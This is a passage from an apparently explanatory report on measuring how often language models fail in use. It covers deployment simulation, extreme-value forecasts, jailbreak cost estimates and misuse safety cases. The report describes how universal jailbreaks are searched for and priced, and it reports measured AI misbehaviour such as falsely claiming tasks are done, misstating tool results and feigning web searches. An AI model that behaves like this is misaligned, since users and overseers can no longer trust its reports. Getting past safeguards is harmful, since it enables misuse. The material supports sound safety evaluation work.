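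$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1$$

The score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, so it penalizes false reassurance more than false alarm. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, the paper adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. After the adjustment, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

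In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method that narrows down the internal numbers in stages. Each stage keeps the cases in which the chosen token comes closest to being the output and replaces the rest with altered copies of the kept cases. If half the cases survive each stage and the token becomes the output after 20 stages, its probability is about one in a million.

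Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate.

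These methods calculate the failure probability once someone has specified *p(x)*. Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and nobody has an exact formula for their distribution.

### When testers have a sample of prompts

A sample of prompts can replace the formula if it comes from the same source as the prompts in real use. The sample will usually be much smaller than the number of prompts the model receives after release, so it may not include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of the sampled prompts to forecast how bad the worst ones will be.

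They convert each elicitation probability *e(x)* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *e(x)*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. In practice, this means that −log *e(x)* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the following made-up example, it shrinks to two-thirds:

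| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Continuing the hundredfold rise between the first two rows would give 1% for 10,000 prompts, 100% for 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% for a million. But the forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed once in 100,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.03% instead of 1.7%.

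Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%
- **Aggregate risk:** the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* prompts once, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - e(x_i))$

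Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts are each answered once, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The measure is less useful when failures are common, because ten expected failures already give an aggregate risk of 99.995%, and a thousand would give almost the same figure.

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To keep the cost down, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, instead of sampling whole answers. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors to factors, so 50 means that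 a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low:

| Measure | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all sample sizes | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

The bell curve does worse because it is fitted mainly to ordinary prompts, just as a single curve fitted to lane changes mostly describes the harmless ones. The averages also include some very large errors. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. These forecasts were correct in 75% of cases.

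These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in real use come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiment because the researchers drew both sets from the same 100,000 requests. All of those requests were for dangerous instructions, so the forecasts apply to a given number of such requests, not to a month of ordinary use.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer with a popular chatbot already has a large sample of what users ask. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, uses it as follows:

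1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

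The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. The grader checked for 20 kinds of failure. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and others were deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

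Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation method could predict which failures would become more or less common. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three launches, 13 of the failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%).

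Three of the six misses from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so there was no difference to base a prediction on. The other three were real errors. Prompts that an old model failed on can show whether those particular weaknesses have been fixed, but a new model may fail more often on other prompts.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but part of this simply reflects the fact that some failures are always much more common than others. A stricter test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

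| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Uses web search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

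The simulation did better than the unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate stayed about the same. The average also depends heavily on individual categories, because the scoring rule gives the most weight to common failures. The simulation would have done better on average if the category for invented facts were left out, and much worse if the category for tool results were.

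The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered these forecasts, the second set, in April, when the model was already public but they had not yet seen its real failure rates. The first set also did no better than assuming that failure rates would stay the same.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The failure rates didn't match the actual ones, whereas in a perfect simulation they would have. This indicated that most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect the main difference was the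 software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed.

They also isolated the effect of old prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2 conversations with those in GPT-5.4 conversations. If the simulation of the product had been perfect, old prompts would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations were therefore a fairly good exposure model for these two similar models, released a few months apart.

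### Looking for rarer failures in the same conversations

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Driving engineers make the same correction when they test dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur on the road.

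Suppose a developer has 100 million past conversations, and a quick filter marks 0.1% of them as risky. The new model writes replies in 50,000 marked conversations and 50,000 unmarked ones. It fails 50 times in the marked group and never in the other. The estimated failure rate is

$$0.001 \times \frac{50}{50{,}000} + 0.999 \times \frac{0}{50{,}000} = 1 \text{ in a million}$$

If all the failures are in the marked group, an ordinary random sample of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

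However, even if 50,000 unmarked conversations contain no failures, the failure rate in unmarked conversations could still be up to about 60 in a million. If the filter misses an important kind of failure, the total could be around 60 times the estimate. The developer can reduce this uncertainty only by testing more unmarked conversations or by having good evidence that the filter works.

### Public conversations as a substitute

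Researchers outside the company usually can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts for three newer models based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The forecasts from public data also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

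Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The errors were around 37 times as large for six kinds of failure involving tool use or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they contained little for an agent to do.

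Outside testers also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the prompts to compare models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, the auditing tool that invents its own scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This suggests testers may be able to rank models without knowing what users will ask, even when they can't estimate how often each model will fail. The agreement might also mean that both methods mostly measure ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, rather than rare and serious ones. The judge was an OpenAI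 model and may have favoured models from the same company. Replacing it hardly changed the order, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

### When old conversations no longer match

Suppose a chatbot gains the ability to send emails. Its old conversations contain no sessions in which a user checked a draft, asked for changes and told the chatbot to send it to 500 customers, so the simulation will never test whether the new model sends the wrong draft. Oversampling can't help because there are no such sessions to sample. The developer can write the missing conversations but won't know how often they will occur.

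Users also change their behaviour without any new tools. If a model gets better at programming, people may give it larger projects, and if it starts making mistakes, they may check its answers more closely. OpenAI's simulation generates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how the new model's answers would change the rest of the conversation. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

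Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week for one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, because these are probably closest to what users will ask next. The models in the study did much the same job, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

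Recorded driving data goes out of date too, since people may treat automated cars differently from cars with human drivers. But a new version of the driving software still drives on the same roads, among vehicles that obey the same physics. Engineers can also fit curves to recorded cut-ins and extend them beyond the recorded values. They can't extend a curve in this way from conversations about recipes to estimate how often users will ask an agent to manage their bank accounts.

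Language-model developers can check a forecast more easily than developers of automated cars can. OpenAI collected 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in two weeks, enough to measure failures that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, whereas a fleet of automated cars might have to drive a billion miles to confirm its crash rate. A language-model developer who releases a new tool to a small group first can also collect relevant conversations before everyone has it, although the first users may not be typical.

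For a new product with no suitable records, developers can simulate users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, does this for the agents that help customers with their cards. Language models play the customers and make up the results of the agent's tool calls. Across four versions of one agent, failure scores in simulated conversations correlated strongly with those in real ones. Four versions are too few to show how reliable the method is, but it is meant only to select promising versions for trials with real customers, and the researchers don't think that requires exact forecasts of real rates.

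OpenAI now also simulates work by agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing the model. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from inside OpenAI, the comparison is better evidence of how the two models differ than of how often customers will see such misbehaviour.

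### What bounds can offer

A tester who knows almost nothing about future users can still calculate a range. Suppose red-teaming finds a type of prompt on which the model fails 30% of the time. If the model has *N* conversations a day and a share *s* of them contain such a prompt, the expected number of failures is

$$N \times s \times 0.3$$

If there are a billion conversations a day and the share is between one in 100 million and one in 100,000, the model would fail between 3 and 3,000 times a day. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the share. If the 30% failure rate is based on 100 independent answers, its 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 40%, so testing the prompt more often would barely narrow the range of daily failures.

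Such a wide range can still be enough to decide whether to fix the failure. If the failure is so serious that even three a day are too many, the developer should fix it without first estimating the share. If it is a mildly rude reply, 3,000 a day might be tolerable. The developer needs a better estimate of the share only when the acceptable number is between three and 3,000 a day.

The 30% depends on how users word their prompts, so Angell and colleagues advise against judging a model's behaviour in use from a single request. A cautious tester would use the lowest and highest rates across many plausible wordings instead of one average.

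The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication for failure rates measured on 90 prompts. GPT-OSS gave gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma more often gave answers that merely failed to refuse (14.1%). Counting gibberish as a failure would add 61 million failures per billion prompts for GPT-OSS and almost none for Gemma. Both the multiplication and the comparison apply only to prompts like the 90 tested, so *N* should be the number of such prompts rather than the chatbot's total traffic.

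The range from 3 to 3,000 covers only one type of prompt. An upper limit on *all* failures has to include prompts that nobody has tested. If these make up 1% of a billion daily conversations and the tester knows nothing about how the model handles them, the limit is ten million failures a day.

A test without any failures seems to limit how high the real-world failure rate can be, even when nobody knows what users will ask. If a model has a failure probability *P*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is $(1-P)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when *P* is about 3/*n*, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, limits the failure rate to 0.57%. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones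 whose results are slightly correlated, they may be only as informative as about 150 independent prompts.

That limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test. Kaur points out that a clean result gives no limit for other prompts unless the tester assumes some connection between them and the test prompts. A model could pass every test and still fail on a kind of question that makes up most of real use but is missing from the test set. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another safety benchmark with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On a measure of word use, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real questions. But the real questions came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble attackers' prompts.

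Kaur also shows how a search that finds nothing can be useful even though it doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Testers rarely know these percentages, because they would have to run the same campaign against models already known to be safe or unsafe. Hundreds of prompts within one campaign count as a single trial if the attacker learns from each reply.

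The most practical way to narrow the range is to measure how often users send the dangerous type of prompt. This requires only a random sample of conversations and a classifier that recognises the type, not a model of everything users ask. If the classifier finds no such prompts in a million conversations, their true share is probably below 3 in a million. At a failure rate of 30%, this reduces the upper limit from 3,000 failures a day to 900. If the classifier recognises only half of these prompts, the limit is 1,800. The limit also holds only while users' habits stay the same, and anyone who learns that a prompt works can send it as often as they like.

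## Should a found failure be weighted by natural frequency or by a worst-case adversary?

Testers can weight the failures they find in two ways. Natural weighting multiplies each failure by how often it comes up in ordinary use. The total is the failure probability, the sum of *p(x) e(x)*. Worst-case weighting drops *p(x)* and assumes that somebody will choose the input on which the system fails most often, so the total becomes the maximum of *e(x)*. The two can disagree about what to repair, as in this made-up example of a chatbot with three bad prompts:

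| Prompt | Share of ordinary conversations | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| B | 1 in a billion | 90% |
| C | 1 in a billion | 85% |

Prompt A causes 99.8% of the failures in ordinary use, so natural weighting ranks it first. An attacker would ignore A and use B. If the developer repaired B, the attacker would switch to C and still succeed 85% of the time. Every repair reduces the total failures in ordinary use, but it stops an attacker only if no other prompt works nearly as well.

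Weighting failures by natural frequency suits accidents. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van isn't looking for weaknesses in the car's software, so repairing the most common failures prevents the most crashes. Lee and colleagues pointed out that some crash is almost always reachable, so worst-case weighting would hardly distinguish a good driving system from a bad one. Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to break it either. In deliberate misuse, though, the attacker chooses the input, so a failure can matter even if its natural probability is low.

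### Hostile road users and innocent chatbot users

People sometimes interfere with self-driving cars on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An exposure model built from earlier recordings would have given this a probability close to zero, and likewise for someone altering a speed-limit sign so that a car's camera misreads it.

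Worst-case weighting would overstate these dangers, though, because a person has to go to the sign to alter it, and the change affects only the cars that pass. A tester could instead estimate how many people would alter a sign, how many cars would pass before someone repaired it, and how many of those cars would misread it.

Chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers without being attacked. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI sent four models 180 technical requests, ten times each. The requests were suited to misuse, but most didn't state a harmful purpose. Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once to 15 of them, and the other three models did so for two between them. No model answered any of another 180 requests that stated a harmful intent more openly.

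A student could innocently ask a question similar to one of those 15, and a person in distress could receive harmful advice without trying to get around any safeguard. The frequency of such questions matters, and a test that looks only for the strongest attack could miss these failures.

An attack discovered by one adversary can also become common among ordinary users. Suppose someone finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards and posts it online. If 10,000 people a day then use it successfully, many of them out of curiosity, it produces 10,000 harmful answers if the developer blocks it within a day and 300,000 if that takes a month. A simulation based on conversations from the month before the post would not include the prompt. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

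### An attacker with a limited budget

Pure worst-case weighting is also too blunt for comparing chatbots. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Scoring those systems only on whether an attack exists would rate them all the same, although experts took ten minutes to defeat one and more than seven hours to defeat another.

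A middle course is to ask what an attacker can achieve with a limited amount of time or money. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

This has the same form as Jones and colleagues' aggregate risk, except that every attempt comes from someone trying to cause the failure.

| Attempts | Success if *q* is 1 in 10,000 | Success if *q* is 1 in 100,000 |
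|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

At one cent per attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $100. Making the model ten times as resistant lowers this attacker's chance of success from 63% to 9.5%, but an attacker with ten times the budget would again have a 63% chance. Developers can also make attempts more expensive by closing accounts. If they close each account after 50 suspicious requests, 10,000 attempts require 200 accounts.

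The formula can be badly wrong if attempts aren't independent. Suppose 1% of harmful requests succeed once in 100 attempts and the rest never do. The average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but even with 10,000 attempts at each request, an attacker gets answers to only 1% of the requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in real attacks, where successes came mostly in the first few rounds and further rounds added less and less. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

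Testers can avoid assuming independence by recording when each success occurs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the survival curve, a tool from medical statistics. For each harmful goal, the testers note which strategy in a sequence is the first to work. The curve shows the share of goals still unmet after each strategy.

Suppose an attacker achieves 60% of goals against each of two models within ten strategies. Against the first model, the first strategy achieves all of these, while against the second, each strategy achieves another 6% of goals. The attack success rates are equal after ten strategies, but an attacker who can try only two succeeds on 60% of goals against the first model and 12% against the second. *Helpful to a Fault* captures this difference by measuring the area under the curve of the share of goals achieved against the number of strategies tried, which is larger when successes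 come early.

### What it takes to defeat safeguards

AISI measures effort in hours of expert work. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to defeat using a publicly known weakness, while the second took seven hours and required a new attack. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports a similar gap between topics in *State of Jailbreaks*, with five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to defeat.

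AISI attributes the differences in models' resistance to attack mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation.

Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in dollars. They combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, and tested them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields.

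| Model | Universal attacks, random | Universal attacks, expert-guided | Average cost per universal attack, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The last column divides the total spending by the number of successful attacks, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model a thrifty attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred. The search ends with the first combination that works reliably. The estimated cost is higher if the successful attacks are mostly variants of one idea, because the attacker then has to find that idea.

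For chemical weapons, this attacker would spend an estimated $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick first test, the costs would be $719 and about $3,300. The dollar cost therefore depends heavily on how the attacker works, but the models' ranking by cost stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

For models with no successful attack, the reported lower limit is about $14,200 in each field. This figure uses 3/*n* as the upper limit on the success rate after *n* tests without a success, so it applies only to someone who draws attacks from the same collection, which leaves out methods that adapt to the model's replies.

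Timm and colleagues found no universal attack on GPT-5.5, but AISI developed one against its cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, which may explain part of the difference, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

The hours also depend on how testers record time and define success. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests, participants reported their own development time, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. A stricter standard would lengthen the measured time even if the safeguards stayed the same.

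None of these figures measures the effort needed to cause harm. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and someone with accurate instructions may still fail to carry them out. But many people can reuse one successful attack. If a thousand people reuse an attack that took an expert seven hours to develop, the development time averages 25 seconds per person.

### Adding ordinary and hostile use together

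Most systems have both kinds of user, so a developer can add the two risks. Let *N* be the number of conversations and *h* the share that are hostile. The expected harm is

$$R = N\,\big[(1-h)\,P_o\,C_o + h\,P_a\,C_a\big]$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the probability of failure in an ordinary conversation, and *C<sub>o</sub>* is the average harm from such a failure. *P<sub>a</sub>* and *C<sub>a</sub>* are the same quantities for a hostile conversation. Weighting failures by natural frequency gives *P<sub>o</sub>*, and tests with a limited budget give *P<sub>a</sub>*.

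Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, and one unit of harm is the harm from an average ordinary failure. The ranges below are invented, but they reflect how differently developers can measure each quantity:

| Quantity | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure probability, *P<sub>o</sub>* | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 |
| Hostile share, *h* | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
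| Attack success, *P<sub>a</sub>* | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Harm per successful attack, *C<sub>a</sub>* | 10 units | 10,000 units | 1,000 |

Ordinary use causes between 1,000 and 2,000 units of harm a day, while hostile use causes between 1 unit and 50 million units. A better estimate of *P<sub>o</sub>* would barely narrow the range for the total, and even perfect red-teaming would narrow it only by a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many attackers there are and how much damage they can do, and no test of the model can measure either.

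The balance depends on the type of failure. If the failure is a rude reply, an attacker who provokes one harms almost nobody, so *C<sub>a</sub>* is close to zero and natural weighting is enough. If the model helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands, the hostile term can dominate even when attackers are extremely rare.

The quantities also influence each other. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards may look for another model that will help them. A developer with weak safeguards may therefore end up with a higher proportion of hostile users. A developer that improves its safeguards may send attackers to a competitor, which lowers its own risk but may not lower the public's.

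### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use the effort a red team needs to evade its safeguards to estimate the expected harm from misuse.

The developer's experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered after each hour of work. Members keep their accounts throughout, because constant bans would disrupt the test. When a member would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds to their recorded time the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

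The next step estimates the harm from people who attempt an attack:

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

In this formula, *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f<sub>T</sub>(t)* describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

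The red-team results enter through *p(t)*. Suppose a plan requires *r* requests, and a person using an assistant without safeguards makes *Q* requests a day. The plan then takes *r/Q* days. If defeating safeguards takes another *E(r)* days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after *r/Q* + *E(r)* days.

In a made-up example, ten people a year each spend 60 days on an attempt. Each has a 1% chance of success without an assistant and a 5% chance with an unprotected one. If getting past safeguards takes 30 of the 60 days, they make only as much progress as they would in 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and their chance of success is 2%.

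| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Protected assistant | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The safeguards prevent three-quarters of the added risk in this example, even though a determined person can still defeat them.

The assumption that attempts are independent is weak. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the 30 days shrink to almost nothing for all ten people at once, and the added risk returns to 0.4. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because people in the middle of an attempt still need time to finish. A developer that responds within one month would act in time. But the simulation assumes that publishing the jailbreak doesn't attract more people, which is probably too optimistic.

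The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000, so skilled groups would need a separate analysis. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause great harm. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Using cautious values for every input could make the calculation safer to rely on, but might also raise so many false alarms that developers stop taking the alarms seriously.

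### Hostile use changes over time

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. Events in autumn 2026 suggest that such a number can go out of date within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen attackers exploit weaknesses as fast as they were being discovered.

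Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were using software originally designed for red-teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited weaknesses that were already known, but could now attack faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

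In the budget formula, *k* went up. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who told a hacker conference that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome. In the worst case, the analyst said, attackers can "start a new session and try, try again". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to fundamentally change their goals.

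The NCSC dates the rise from September, so it may have begun before anyone recognised it. A developer who estimates *h* from past incidents could also recognise a rise late. The size of the rise is also unclear. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported on 1 December that some companies couldn't keep up with demand, but not all companies agreed. Because many attackers use open models, the rise doesn't show how the hostile share of any one developer's traffic has changed.

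### Does red-teaming have to prove too much?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued that companies and regulators expected red-teaming to prove more than it could. They examined six public exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what resources to assume the attacker has. Some researchers assume that an attacker can only send prompts, while others assume access to the training data. Feffer and colleagues considered it close to "security theater" to present such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every safety concern.

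The six exercises support several of these complaints. All six found problems, but no company withheld its model as a result, and no full cost was reported for any of them. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A risk that takes longer to expose could therefore go untested, although a patient attacker might find it.

Timm and colleagues propose a minimal standard that doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers exist. Failing it shows that a developer lacks safeguards its competitors already use, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure. The standard treats red-teaming as falsification, which Feffer and colleagues don't dispute. They found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they call existing tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient".

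Clymer and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply by tying the results to the decision to release a model. Their hypothetical developer sets a risk limit in advance, doesn't release a model that exceeds it, and keeps testing after release. This answers the complaint that bad results have no consequences, but only if a real developer adopts such a limit and keeps to it.

The disagreement about attackers' resources is harder to settle. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every red team state its time, computing power and money, and ask whether these match a real adversary's. Reports that give the hours and dollars testers spent now meet part of that recommendation, but a developer still has to judge how much a real attacker would be willing to spend.
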